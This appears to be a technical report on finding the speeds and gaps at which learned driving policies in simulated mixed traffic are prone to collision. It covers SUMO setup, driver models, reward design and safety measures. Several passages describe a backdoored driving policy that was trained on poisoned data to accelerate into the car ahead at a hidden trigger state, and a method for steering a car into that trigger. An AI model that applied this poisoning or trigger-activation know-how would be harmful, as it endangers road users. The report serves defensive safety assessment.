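# Finding the Speeds and Gaps at Which Learned Driving Policies Are Most Vulnerable to Collision in Mixed Traffic

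## What is being looked for, and why speeds and gaps matter

A self-driving car spends much of its time following another car. Many times a minute, its controller uses a few measurements, chiefly the car's own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the distance between them, to command acceleration or braking. In many research vehicles, the controller is a learned policy, which is a trained function, usually a neural network, whose rules were not written by hand. A learned policy may drive well at almost every combination of speeds and distance and still act dangerously at a few. The assessor's job is to find those combinations in simulation before the policy goes onto the road.

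Suppose an automated car is travelling at 4.0 m/s (about 14 km/h) behind a car travelling at 2.0 m/s, with a bumper-to-bumper gap of 2.4 m. If both hold their speeds, they collide after 1.2 seconds. If the automated car immediately brakes at 3 m/s², it matches the speed of the car ahead in about 0.7 seconds, with roughly 1.7 m to spare. If it accelerates instead, they collide in about a second. At these speeds and this gap, the policy's next command determines which of these happens.

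In *Stop-and-Go*, Wang, Sarkar and colleagues (2020) trained a driving policy in simulation, then retrained a copy on a mixture of genuine data and false examples so that it would accelerate near one chosen state, with the automated car at 4.02 m/s, the car ahead at 1.99 m/s and a gap of 2.36 m. Such a state is a hidden trigger, meaning that the tampered policy acts harmfully there but normally elsewhere. In the test run, the automated car was travelling at 3.99 m/s, 2.17 m behind a car travelling at 2.23 m/s. The original policy braked at 2.98 m/s² and avoided a collision. The tampered copy accelerated at 0.78 m/s² and hit the car ahead one second later. It also crashed in all 20 further simulations, each with different starting traffic.

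### Car-following and the three-number state

In mixed traffic, automated and human-driven vehicles share the road. Some engineering papers, including *Optimal Control of ODE Car-Following Models* (2025), call this mixed-autonomy traffic. In car-following, a driver, human or automated, adjusts speed to the leader, the vehicle directly ahead in the same lane. The gap is the distance from the automated vehicle's front bumper to the leader's rear bumper. (Wang and colleagues measure from front bumper to front bumper in parts of their derivation, which adds a car's length, but their 2.36 m is a gap as defined here.) The closing speed is the automated vehicle's speed minus the leader's. A state is one combination of the two speeds and the gap.

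These three quantities matter because, together with the two cars' accelerations over time, they determine whether and when the cars touch. Over a short time step, the gap shrinks by the closing speed multiplied by the length of the step. The speeds change only through acceleration, which the policy sets for its own car and the leader's driver sets for the other. No single quantity marks danger by itself, because the distance needed to eliminate a closing speed grows with the square of that speed. Behind a leader at steady speed, braking at 3 m/s² eliminates a closing speed of 2 m/s in 0.7 m but needs 2.7 m to eliminate 4 m/s.

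A policy's inputs are not always limited to the two speeds and the gap. On a two-lane track, Wang and colleagues' policy also needed information about the cars ahead and behind in both lanes. In *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024) trained a policy that receives the two speeds, the gap, half a second of the car's own speed history, and target speeds for the road up to 1 km ahead. Two cars with the same speeds and gap can therefore get different commands from that policy, so an assessor who works with only those three numbers has to fix the remaining inputs or vary them deliberately.

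### How reinforcement learning produces a driving policy

Most of the policies in this report are trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trying actions and receiving scores. Demontis, Pintor and colleagues (2021) explain the terms with driving examples in *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Security with Application to Autonomous Driving*. The learner, or agent, observes a state and takes an action, such as accelerating. The environment, here a traffic simulator, computes the next state and returns a reward, a number that measures how well the action turned out. The policy is the rule that links each state to an action. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, usually just under 1, makes later rewards count for less.

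Wang and colleagues use two neural networks for this, an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy itself, which takes in speeds and positions and outputs an acceleration. It is the only network the car needs after training. The critic estimates the discounted sum of rewards that will follow a given action in a given state. Training corrects the critic until its estimate for one moment agrees with the reward just received plus its discounted estimate for the next moment. It also shifts the actor towards actions that the critic rates more highly.

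What the policy learns depends on what the reward measures. Wang and colleagues' reward has two parts, one highest when every vehicle on the track drives at the desired speed and the other when no vehicle's speed changes from one step to the next. Neither counts collisions, so a crash lowers the reward only because stopped cars fall short of the desired speed. Lichtlé and colleagues penalise fuel use, hard acceleration and gaps outside a set range, and leave collision prevention to a separate rule that overrides the network and brakes at 3 m/s² whenever the estimated time to collision drops to 6 seconds or less. For a car travelling at 4.0 m/s, 2.4 m behind one travelling at 2.0 m/s, the rule's formula gives about 0.7 seconds, so the car would brake whatever the network's output. Both designs train the network mainly to keep traffic smooth on average, and states that seldom come up in training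 have little weight in that average.

### Why anyone puts such policies in traffic

The motive is to reduce congestion. In 2008, Sugiyama and colleagues in Japan asked the drivers of 22 cars to cruise at 30 km/h around a 230 m circular track (Institute of Physics, *An accident?*, 2008). The track had no junctions, lane changes or obstructions, but small differences in speed grew until some cars briefly stopped and a jam travelled backwards round the circle. The usual explanation is that a driver notices late that the car ahead has slowed, so they brake harder and cause a larger disturbance for the driver behind.

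Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, repeated the set-up on a 260 m ring with 21 or 22 cars, one of which could control its own speed while a person steered. In their first experiment a wave appeared after 79 seconds. They switched the controller on at 126 seconds and raised its desired speed in steps. At 7.5 m/s, which almost exactly matched the average speed of the traffic, the wave had nearly gone:

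| Measure, all cars on the ring | Wave, human driving | One car controlled, 7.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of speed (m/s) | 3.31 | 0.64 |
| Fuel use (litres per 100 km) | 24.6 | 14.1 |
| Hard braking (events per vehicle per km) | 8.58 | 0.12 |
| Throughput (vehicles per hour) | 1,827 | 2,085 |

At 8.0 m/s the controlled car was faster than the traffic, and a wave came back. Another wave formed when the human driver took over again.

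These figures slightly overstate the method's benefit because they compare the wave with the best interval under control, and because the other drivers were told to close any gap that opened, which kept them from smoothing the wave themselves. In a second experiment, a trained human who tried to hold a steady speed halved the standard deviation. The damping comes from one car driving smoothly, and automation is a convenient way to achieve this. Still, the wave formed and shrank in all three of the team's experiments, the third of which used a different automatic controller.

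The controller in the first experiment, FollowerStopper, was hand-written. It divides the possible combinations of gap and speed difference into regions where the car drives at the desired speed, adapts to the leader, or stops. The car must stop when the gap is less than 4.5 m plus one third of the squared closing speed (in metres and metres per second). At a closing speed of 2 m/s, this threshold is 5.8 m, so FollowerStopper would stop the car if the gap were 2.4 m. Anyone can work out by hand what it will do in any state. The weights of a neural network cannot be read this way, so an assessor has to find out by other means where a learned policy brakes and where it does not.

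Wang and colleagues say researchers turned to learning because a trained policy can cope with road layouts for which the simple controllers were not built. In their own simulation of a 230 m ring with 21 vehicles, the learned policy removed the waves about 50 seconds after they switched it on, and the traffic settled at roughly 3.8 m/s with about 5 m between cars. An automated car doing 4.0 m/s on that ring is therefore at about its normal speed. The dangerous state differs from normal in that the car ahead is moving at half that speed and the gap is half its normal size, both of which are plausible in dense traffic.

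The work has since moved from a closed track to public roads. In November 2022 a consortium of universities ran 100 automated cars in dense traffic on Interstate 24 near Nashville, then the largest test of automated vehicles built to smooth traffic. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) describes the learned controllers deployed there. During the same campaign, Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023), in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, found that a single car under hand-designed control, in one of four lanes, reduced the speed oscillations around it. The fuel figures for learned control come from simulation, where Lichtlé and colleagues report savings of over 15% with 4% of vehicles automated, on recorded journeys with many stop-and-go waves. A policy that can smooth the flow of the twenty cars behind it can also stop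 them by crashing, as the tampered policy did to all the traffic on Wang and colleagues' simulated ring.

### Safety and security

Safety concerns ordinary disturbances, such as a lead car braking for a queue, a driver reacting late or a slightly wrong sensor reading. Nobody intends these to cause a collision, so it makes sense to ask how often each occurs. Security concerns a neighbouring driver who chooses whatever physically possible behaviour is worst for the policy. Even if that behaviour is rare in ordinary traffic, the policy is still at risk because the driver is not acting at random. Wang and colleagues suggest insurance fraud as a motive, since many countries hold the car behind responsible for a rear-end collision and the driver in front could make a claim.

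Hostile driving can look ordinary. In *Physical Backdoor Trigger Activation of Autonomous Vehicle using Reachability Analysis*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) computed a ten-second approach to a trigger state, during which the leader slows at only 0.07 m/s² and then holds its speed. A monitor for harsh braking would miss it. Security also covers how the policy was trained, since someone with access to the training data may have planted the trigger, as Wang and colleagues did.

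### Three questions about one state

A state belongs to the unavoidable-collision set if nothing the automated vehicle can do within the limits of its brakes and tyres would prevent a collision. Membership does not depend on the policy, so retraining cannot remove a state from the set. Consider an automated vehicle travelling at 4.0 m/s, 2.4 m behind a leader travelling at 2.0 m/s. If the leader holds its speed, this state is not in the set, since the original policy braked and avoided a collision from nearly the same state. Even if the leader brakes to a standstill at 3 m/s², an automated vehicle that brakes equally hard from the same instant stops with about 0.4 m left.

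The security-critical region is the set of states from which a neighbouring vehicle, acting within physical limits, can push a fixed policy, flaws included, into the collision within a stated time. Li and colleagues use the term "security-critical areas". For the tampered copy, the 2.4 m state is in this region, because the leader can cause the collision just by keeping a steady speed. It is less clear whether the state is in the region for the original policy, which avoided the collision when the leader drove at about 2.2 m/s. That run did not test any other leader behaviour.

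*Does this policy collide in ordinary traffic?* Here the policy is fixed and the neighbours drive as people usually do. The answer is a frequency, which depends on exposure, or how often vehicles enter the region in real driving. The tampered copy looks harmless by this standard. Without a hostile leader, it earned an average total reward of 468.2, compared with 469.2 for the original.

For the same time limit and target set (the states the assessor counts as dangerous), the security-critical region contains the other two kinds of state. If a neighbour can force a collision on every possible driver, it can force one on this policy, and a hostile driver can do anything an ordinary driver does. But a security-critical state need not be of either other kind. A policy can drive thousands of kilometres with few or no collisions and still have a large security-critical region, for instance because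 vehicles hardly ever enter it.

The term "backward reachable set" has two meanings in the literature. Li and colleagues use it for the states from which some behaviour of a hostile leader brings the cars into the target set, given that the policy reacts as it was trained to. *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (Tabbara, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a study of camera-based control for robots and cars, uses it for the states from which the agent will eventually fail whatever it does. Someone who reads Li and colleagues' region in the second sense may wrongly conclude that a collision is unavoidable in states where a better policy could prevent it. The opposite mistake, reading Tabbara and colleagues' set in the first sense, is worse because it treats every state outside the set as safe for the controller in the car, when perhaps only a different controller could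 avoid failure there. Before comparing two published regions, it is worth checking whether each definition leaves open the actions of the attacker or those of the defender.

To assess a policy, the assessor first builds a microscopic simulation, which moves every vehicle individually at each time step, and places the policy in it. The assessor then chooses a target set and examines how the policy's own responses, rather than physics, make a state dangerous. Next, the assessor computes the region of dangerous states backwards from the target set, searches for it again by running the policy, and checks whether the region found is the real one. Finally, the assessor makes the policy safer in that region, tests it again, and estimates how often a whole fleet would enter whatever region remains.

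## Setting up the traffic simulation

A simulation can reveal a dangerous state only if its traffic can reach that state and its settings allow the collision to happen. Each choice below therefore affects which speeds and gaps an assessor identifies as dangerous.

Most research on learned policies in mixed traffic uses SUMO (Simulation of Urban Mobility), a microscopic simulator. To train a policy in SUMO, researchers need to connect it to learning software. Wu, Kreidieh and colleagues (2017) built such a link in *Flow*. *Optimizing Mixed Autonomy Traffic Flow With Decentralized Autonomous Vehicles and Multi-Agent RL* (2020), for instance, uses Flow to connect SUMO to RLlib, a reinforcement learning library. Flow divides a traffic task into modules, including the road network, the vehicles, their control laws, the performance measures and the starting positions. An assessor can therefore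 swap the simulated drivers, keep the policy and road the same, and see whether the dangerous range of speeds and gaps shifts.

Newer simulators are much faster. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026) lists GPUDrive at over a million steps per second and recommends such tools for training that needs billions of steps. It recommends SUMO for whole road networks and for studies that vary the share of automated vehicles. For one car following another, simulation speed is seldom the bottleneck, and SUMO's many documented settings are an advantage.

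Flow comes with single-lane and multi-lane rings, a figure of eight, a junction, a merge and an imported map of San Francisco. The single-lane ring is the sensible place to begin because nobody can change lanes, so each car has one leader, and the two cars' speeds and the gap between them describe the encounter. A disturbance that the automated car causes travels backwards through the traffic and, unlike on an open road, comes round to the same car from the front.

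### The simulated human driver

A driver model is a formula that converts a simulated driver's speed, gap and closing speed into an acceleration. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000), in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, used one called the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) to reproduce jams on German motorways, and it has become a standard choice:

acceleration = a × [1 − (v / v₀)^δ − (D / s)²]

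D = s₀ + max(0, vT + vΔv / (2√(ab)))

Here v is the driver's own speed, Δv is the closing speed, s is the gap, and D is the gap the driver wants at that moment. The other symbols are fixed parameters. The values below come from *EnduRL* (Poudel, Li and Heaslip, 2023), except for the desired speed of 30 m/s, which is a typical motorway speed.

| Parameter | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| a | Greatest acceleration, from standstill on an empty road | 1 m/s² |
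| b | Comfortable braking | 1.5 m/s² |
| v₀ | Desired speed on an empty road | 30 m/s |
| T | Time gap the driver keeps to the leader | 1 s |
| s₀ | Gap the driver keeps when stationary | 2 m |
| δ | How sharply acceleration fades near the desired speed | 4 |

The first two terms in the square brackets make the driver speed up towards v₀. The third makes the driver brake, and it grows with the square of the ratio of the desired gap to the actual gap.

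Suppose a simulated human is driving at 4.0 m/s, 2.4 m behind a leader at 2.0 m/s. The desired gap is 2 + 4.0 × 1 + (4.0 × 2.0) / (2√1.5) = 9.27 m. Dividing by the actual gap gives 3.86, and squaring that gives 14.9. The speed term is negligible, so the acceleration is 1 − 14.9, or about −13.9 m/s². Few road cars can brake that hard. SUMO's *Car-Following-Models* page lists default braking limits for passenger cars of 4.5 m/s² normally and 9 m/s² in an emergency, although SUMO applies the first limit less strictly to the IDM than to its own default driver. If the leader held its speed, braking steadily at 0.83 m/s² would be just enough to avoid a collision. The IDM driver brakes much harder because the gap is already far shorter than desired, as well as shrinking.

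Treiber and colleagues call their model accident-free because of this deliberate overreaction. A driver approaching a stationary obstacle at 15 m/s from 50 m away could just avoid a collision by braking constantly at v²/(2s), which is 2.25 m/s². When the closing term dominates, an IDM driver brakes at roughly the square of that deceleration divided by the comfortable deceleration b, or 3.4 m/s² here. Whenever avoiding a collision requires braking harder than b, the driver brakes harder than necessary until b is enough again. SUMO's default driver, which follows the Krauss model, avoids collisions more directly by driving as fast as it can while keeping enough distance to stop if the leader brakes as hard as possible.

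### What a driver who never crashes leaves out

On a single-lane ring full of simulated human drivers, a rear-end collision nearly always involves the learned policy or a mistake in the settings, so collisions are easy to attribute. But because the human baseline is close to zero, collision counts can't be used to judge whether the policy is safer than a person. Researchers instead use near-miss measures such as time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed.

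The simulation can also understate the risk of rear impacts on the automated car. If the policy brakes hard for no reason, the simulated driver behind it notices within one time step and stops in time, but a real driver might be looking at a phone. Counting these impacts requires simulated drivers who make mistakes. SUMO's options include a component that adds errors to drivers' perception and an extended IDM with driving errors built in.

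The cars in front matter most for the security-critical region. A lead car driven by the IDM brakes only for something ahead of it, so it seldom does the worst thing it physically could. To look for states from which a hostile lead car can force a collision, the assessor should set that car's acceleration directly, within physical limits, and let the IDM drive the rest of the traffic.

### The standard test bed

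Wang and colleagues used the 230 m single-lane ring from Wu and colleagues, with IDM drivers in 20 of the 21 vehicles and a learned policy in the other. They trained the policy with DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), an actor-critic method. "Deterministic" means that the trained actor always returns the same acceleration for the same inputs, so an assessor doesn't have to average over random choices. Each network has two hidden layers of 256 units. Training used 80,000 samples and ran for 800 full simulations. The policy receives only data about its own car and the one ahead.

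The reward's two parts, for speed and for smoothness, are both fractions:

r = [v_des − E]⁺ / v_des + [m − C]⁺ / m

E is the root-mean-square difference between the vehicles' speeds and the desired speed v_des, C is the root-mean-square change in their speeds since the previous step, and m is the largest change possible in one step. The sign ⁺ replaces negative values with zero, so each fraction lies between 0 and 1. After a crash that stops all the traffic, the first fraction is 0, but the second is 1 because no speed is changing. If the desired speed were 10 m/s, the reward per step would be 1.38 for smooth traffic at 3.8 m/s and 1 for a blocked ring. A high total reward is therefore poor evidence that a policy avoids collisions.

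All 21 cars begin under human control, and the policy takes over at 100 seconds, once waves have formed. It then needs about 50 seconds to settle the traffic at roughly 3.8 m/s.

The ring's length and the number of cars largely determine that speed. With 21 cars on 230 m, front bumpers are on average 230/21, or just under 11 m, apart. Each car is 5 m long, so the gap between cars is about 6 m. In steady traffic well below the desired speed, an IDM driver's gap is close to s₀ + vT, so with the values in the table the speed should be (6 − 2)/1, or about 4 m/s. This calculation is a useful check on a new set-up. For one of Poudel and colleagues' tests, at 81 vehicles per kilometre, it gives about 5.3 m/s, and they measured 5.25 m/s with an earlier learned controller.

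The run also covers very little of the state space. Dividing both speeds into steps of 0.5 m/s from 0 to 8 m/s and the gap into steps of 1 m from 0 to 20 m gives 5,120 cells. Once traffic settles, the policy stays in one or two of them, where its speed matches the leader's and the gap is 5 or 6 m. If the policy drives for 400 seconds and the assessor records ten samples a second, about 3,500 of the 4,000 samples describe nearly the same state. The earlier waves add variety, but they take each car repeatedly through a similar cycle of speeds and gaps. A closing speed of 2 m/s at a gap of 2.4 m may never occur. Such a run can show that a policy smooths traffic, but it gives almost no information about where the policy would crash.

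### Time step

SUMO's default time step is 1 second, which is far too long for simulating gaps of a few metres. SUMO computes every vehicle's speed from the situation at the previous step, so the step length is the shortest possible reaction time.

A long time step can make the collision region too large. Suppose the policy acts once a second, and the leader drops to 2.0 m/s just after the policy has chosen to hold 4.0 m/s. By the time the policy can respond, a gap of 2.4 m has shrunk to 0.4 m. Slowing to the leader's speed at 3 m/s² uses up 0.67 m of gap, so the cars collide. The same policy acting ten times a second would have braked in time.

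A long time step can also make the region too small. Suppose the policy brakes at 3 m/s² from the original 2.4 m gap, in a simulator that updates the speed first and then moves the car at its new speed for the whole step. With a 1-second step, the car goes from 4.0 to 1.0 m/s and the gap grows, so the log omits a near miss. In the exact calculation the gap falls to 1.73 m, and with a 0.1-second step it falls to 1.83 m. The simulator can also miss collisions. In Eclipse's *Is collision detected if step lenght is high?* (2020), a thread from SUMO's mailing list, the developer Michael Behrisch confirmed that SUMO will not detect a collision if an outside program forces a car to keep up a high speed through it.

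A step of 0.1 seconds is a reasonable starting point. Another developer, Jakob Erdmann, recommended it in Eclipse's *Vehicle performs emergency braking* (2022) for SUMO's adaptive cruise control model, which produces collisions at the default step. However, the short step makes simulated human drivers react unrealistically fast. SUMO can make them decide less often, such as once a second, while still moving the traffic every 0.1 seconds. This only partly reproduces human delay, because when drivers do decide, they respond to the situation 0.1 seconds earlier.

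### Collision settings and the log

An assessor should turn off SUMO's default safety checks before the first run, because otherwise the simulation tests those checks along with the policy. When a learned policy sets a vehicle's speed through TraCI, SUMO's interface for outside programs, the checks can reduce that speed to a safe one. The default mode, 31, has every check on, according to a user on the mailing list (Eclipse, 2022). According to SUMO's *Safety* page, anyone who wants collisions to occur has to disable these checks.

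By default, SUMO also registers a collision before the cars touch, whenever the gap falls below the follower's minimum gap of 2.5 m. It then moves the follower to the next stretch of road on its route. The collision counts even if the follower's policy would have avoided contact. Setting the option *collision.mingap-factor* to 0 restricts the count to physical contact.

The log should contain, for every step:

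- both speeds and the gap, with a note of how the simulator measures the gap;
- every other input the policy received;
- the acceleration the policy commanded and the one the car carried out;
- the speed and gap of the car behind;
- any collision, with the impact speed.

Saving the random seed and all settings lets someone else replay a crash. SUMO can record time to collision, braking rates and headways itself.

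### More realistic drivers

Real traffic accelerates and brakes more sharply than the IDM. Poudel and colleagues compared the two in 2023, using 172,000 accelerations from I-24 MOTION, a set of vehicle trajectories from an American motorway. With random variation added to the IDM, 92% of its accelerations were within 0.5 m/s² of zero, compared with 68% in the recordings, where both acceleration and braking reached 3 m/s².

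The EnduRL method makes each simulated human driver suddenly accelerate or decelerate between 10 and 30 times in six minutes. The strengths are drawn uniformly from −3 to 3 m/s², and the durations are based on the motorway recordings. Only 17% of these disturbances fall within 0.5 m/s² of zero, so they are harsher than a random sample of real driving. EnduRL is therefore more of a stress test than a copy of motorway traffic.

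*CARL* (Poudel, Li and Li, 2024), published a year later, changed how human drivers behave at close range. When the headway is below 5 m, a small neural network trained on the recordings sets the driver's acceleration from the driver's speed, the headway and the leader's speed. Above 5 m, the random draw remains. Whether this helps with a 2.4 m gap depends on how the headway is measured. If it runs from front bumper to front bumper, as in EnduRL's formula for time to collision, a 5 m headway would leave no space between two ordinary cars.

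Both studies put 22 vehicles on a ring at a density of 85 per kilometre, let the traffic settle, and then disturbed it for six minutes. The table gives results with one automated car. Braking demand is the squared closing speed divided by the gap, which is twice the steady braking needed to avoid a collision.

| Controller | EnduRL: time to collision (s) | EnduRL: braking demand (m/s²) | CARL: time to collision (s) | CARL: braking demand (m/s²) |
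|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (all IDM) | 1.25 | 1.19 | 1.82 | 1.62 |
| FollowerStopper | 3.52 | 0.80 | 3.99 | 0.89 |
| Earlier learned policy | 2.25 | 1.38 | 2.39 | 1.23 |
| New safety-focused policy | 5.07 | 0.54 | 7.95 | 0.36 |

The first row reports the worst of 22 cars and the other rows each report a single car, so the first is not a fair baseline, but the others are comparable. The earlier learned policy, a reproduction of Wu and colleagues' design trained among calm drivers, was less safe on both measures than the hand-written FollowerStopper. The new policy's safety margin came with a lower speed. While settling the traffic in CARL's test, it averaged 3.18 m/s, compared with 4.88 m/s for the earlier one. Neither study reports collisions in these tests, so the figures show that a policy's safety margin depends on the drivers around it, but not where it would crash.

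*Analyzing Collision Rates in Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, 2025) measured collisions in a SUMO simulation of 14 junctions and 7,897 vehicles. Human-driven vehicles followed the IDM throughout. Robot vehicles followed it until they came within 30 m of a junction, where a learned policy chose whether to stop or go. When robot vehicles managed 12 of the junctions and made up 80% of traffic, 0.6% of vehicles had at least one collision, compared with 6.9% in the baseline network with 20% robot vehicles.

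Collisions were generally fewer when more junctions were under robot control. The effect of traffic volume was less clear. With a quarter fewer vehicles, the collision rate fell in 13 of 20 comparisons and rose in 7. Fan attributes this to a non-linear interaction between density and the learned policy, but the tables give no error ranges, so chance could explain some of it. The absolute rates are certainly unrealistic, since a rate of 6.9% means more than 500 vehicles in collisions within 17 minutes. Such a study can rank junction layouts in one simulator but cannot predict crashes on a street, and it provides little information about car-following because its conflicts arise at junctions.

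The simulated drivers are still the main weakness. Rahmani and colleagues found in 2026 that SUMO and its main competitors mostly use simple rules or replayed recordings to control surrounding traffic, even though researchers have developed many learned driver models. Learned models are harder to connect to maps and traffic rules, and safety engineers find them harder to predict. They also learn from recordings of what drivers did, whereas an assessor needs to know what those drivers would have done if the automated car had behaved differently. The recordings contain few near misses, so learned models are least reliable in near-collision states, which matter most to an assessor.

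For rare late reactions, Rahmani and colleagues point to models from psychology in which a driver acts once accumulated evidence reaches a threshold. These models reproduce the whole spread of reaction times, including the slow ones that cause crashes. Until they are routine in traffic simulators, it makes sense to compute the vulnerable region of speeds and gaps with several driver models and report how far its edge moves. This comparison does not show whether the result holds on a real road.

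### Errors that distort the region

Most set-up errors leave a recognisable trace in the log:

| Error | Effect on the region | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Time step too long | Too large or too small | The edge moves when the assessor halves the step |
| Safety checks left on | Too small, often empty | Commanded and actual accelerations differ; a dummy policy that always accelerates never crashes |
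| Default collision threshold | Too large: every gap under 2.5 m counts | The log has collisions at positive gaps, and cars jump along the road |
| Uncalibrated drivers | Usually too small, and apparently seldom visited | Simulated accelerations cluster more tightly around zero than recorded ones |
| Data from settled traffic only | Unknown outside a few states | A plot of speeds against gaps shows one dense clump |

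The dummy policy is worth running first because it takes minutes, and a simulation in which nothing can crash makes every policy look safe. It is easier to miss that the data come from settled traffic, because nothing in the run looks wrong. Running the same traffic for longer will not help, so the assessor has to disturb it, script the lead car, or start the cars at chosen speeds and gaps. For the last option, SUMO's insertion checks must be off as well.

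## Deciding which states count as dangerous

Before searching for dangerous states, an assessor needs a rule that classifies every combination of two speeds and a gap as dangerous or not. Traffic engineers have many such rules, called surrogate safety measures because they stand in for crash counts. *Two-dimensional ETTC–labeled longitudinal and lateral conflicts for interpretable real-time crash risk prediction* divides those that compare two vehicles into measures of closeness, of the evasive effort needed, and of the margin left. These measures can disagree about the same state. For example, when the automated car is travelling at 4.0 m/s, 2.4 m behind a leader at 2.0 m/s, some classify the state as dangerous and others do not.

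### Time to collision and required deceleration

Analysts call a state dangerous when its time to collision, the gap divided by the closing speed, falls below a threshold. *Experimental investigation of the multianticipation mechanism*, a study of commercial driver assistance, sets the threshold at 3 seconds. The time to collision here is 1.2 seconds, so the state is clearly dangerous by that standard.

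Required deceleration, the steady braking that just avoids contact, is the squared closing speed divided by twice the gap, which is 0.83 m/s² for this state. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which governs the approval of automated lane-keeping systems for motorways, defines an imminent collision risk as one that braking below 5 m/s² cannot avert. If an assessor uses 5 m/s² as the threshold, this state is far from dangerous.

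The two measures disagree because required deceleration equals the closing speed divided by twice the time to collision. A car closing at 20 m/s on a leader 24 m ahead also has 1.2 seconds left, but it must brake at 8.3 m/s², ten times as hard. Time to collision therefore exaggerates danger in slow traffic relative to fast traffic. Both measures also miss the danger of following too closely. If two cars travel 5 m apart at 30 m/s, the closing speed is zero, so the time to collision is infinite and the required deceleration is zero.

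### The safe distance of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

To catch that case, a measure has to allow for the leader braking. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules that turns the legal idea of reasonable care into formulas. They worked at Mobileye, a company that develops driving systems. For one car behind another, the minimum safe gap is:

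d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_r) − v_f² / (2·b_f)

If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero. The formula describes a leader that brakes suddenly while the rear car accelerates for its whole response time before braking. The values below come from *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (Mattas, Albano and colleagues, 2022), a study from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

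| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| v_r, v_f | Speeds of the rear and front car | 4.0 and 2.0 m/s |
| ρ | Response time of the rear car | 0.75 s |
| a | Hardest acceleration during the response time | 3 m/s² |
| b_r | Braking that the rear car guarantees afterwards | 6 m/s² |
| b_f | Hardest braking expected of the front car | 6 m/s² |

The four terms total about 6.8 m (3.00 + 0.84 + 3.26 − 0.33). The actual gap of 2.4 m is well below that, so the state is dangerous. The formula gives 35 m for the two cars at 30 m/s.

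A car that follows the rule never hits its leader from behind, as long as the leader never brakes harder than b_f or reverses. The proof by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues considers the moment when the gap first shrinks to d. By definition, d is enough room for the rear car to respond after a delay, brake at b_r and stop, so a rear car that does so cannot hit the leader before the danger has passed or both cars have stopped. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) restates the rule as a theorem in a formal verification of RSS.

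The guarantee depends on well-chosen parameters, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set. Raising b_f extends the guarantee to leaders that brake harder but requires larger gaps. With b_f set to infinity, the rear car must treat every leader as a stationary object, and the safe gap at 30 m/s grows from 35 m to 110 m. In slow traffic the response time matters more. For a policy that acts ten times a second, ρ = 0.1 s might be justified, which cuts the safe gap in the 2.4 m state from 6.8 m to 1.6 m. That state counts as safe when ρ is below about 0.22 s.

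The parameters also determine whether ordinary driving counts as dangerous. On the 230 m ring, traffic settles at about 3.8 m/s with gaps of 5 to 6 m. With the values in the table, the safe gap at that speed is 5.5 m, so small fluctuations would move smooth traffic in and out of the dangerous set.

### The collision condition of Li and colleagues

Li and colleagues built their target set around what the tampered policy does. Their condition tests whether the cars would touch within a short time t if the automated car accelerated at a fixed rate a while the leader held its speed:

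g = v_leader·t + gap − (v_AV·t + a·t²) ≤ 0

With the suggested t of 1 second and a = 0.5 m/s², the 2.4 m state gives g = 2.0 + 2.4 − (4.0 + 0.5) = −0.1 m, so it counts as dangerous.

However, a car that accelerates steadily covers v·t + ½·a·t², and the published condition leaves out the ½. With the ½ restored, g is +0.15 m and the state is not dangerous. Wang and colleagues' test run, in which their tampered copy hit the leader after one second, supports the corrected form. For that run's speeds, gap and acceleration, and a leader that holds its speed, the corrected form gives a contact time of 1.01 seconds and the published form gives 0.89 seconds.

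Leaving out the ½ is the same as doubling the assumed acceleration. It moves the edge of the target set outwards by ½·a·t², which is 0.25 m in this example but 2 m for an acceleration of 1 m/s² over 2 seconds. For an accelerating car the error is cautious, since it adds harmless states and removes no dangerous ones. Still, anyone comparing a region with the one Li and colleagues published needs to know whether each was calculated with the ½.

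The condition also compares positions only at the end of the interval. This is enough while the automated car accelerates, but it can miss a crash if the rate entered is for braking. Suppose a car at 6 m/s brakes at 3 m/s², starting 2.4 m behind a leader at a steady 2 m/s. It hits the leader after 0.9 seconds. After 2 seconds, however, the corrected g is +0.4 m, because in the calculation the automated car has driven through the leader and dropped back behind it. The assessor should check every moment up to t.

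### Why the answers differ

Each measure is a short prediction, and the predictions start from different assumptions about what the two drivers do next.

| Measure | Leader | Automated car | Result | Dangerous? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | Holds speed | Holds speed | 1.2 s | Yes (threshold 3 s) |
| Required deceleration | Holds speed | Brakes at once | 0.83 m/s² | No (threshold 5 m/s²) |
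| RSS, response time 0.75 s | Brakes at 6 m/s² | Accelerates, then brakes at 6 m/s² | Needs 6.8 m | Yes |
| RSS, response time 0.1 s | Brakes at 6 m/s² | Accelerates, then brakes at 6 m/s² | Needs 1.6 m | No |
| Li and colleagues, as published | Holds speed | Accelerates at 0.5 m/s² for 1 s | −0.1 m | Yes |
| Li and colleagues, with ½ | Holds speed | Accelerates at 0.5 m/s² for 1 s | +0.15 m | No |

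The right assumptions depend on the use. Working backwards from the target set already accounts for everything a hostile leader might do. An RSS distance also assumes the leader's worst behaviour, so using it as the target would count that behaviour twice and make the resulting region far too large.

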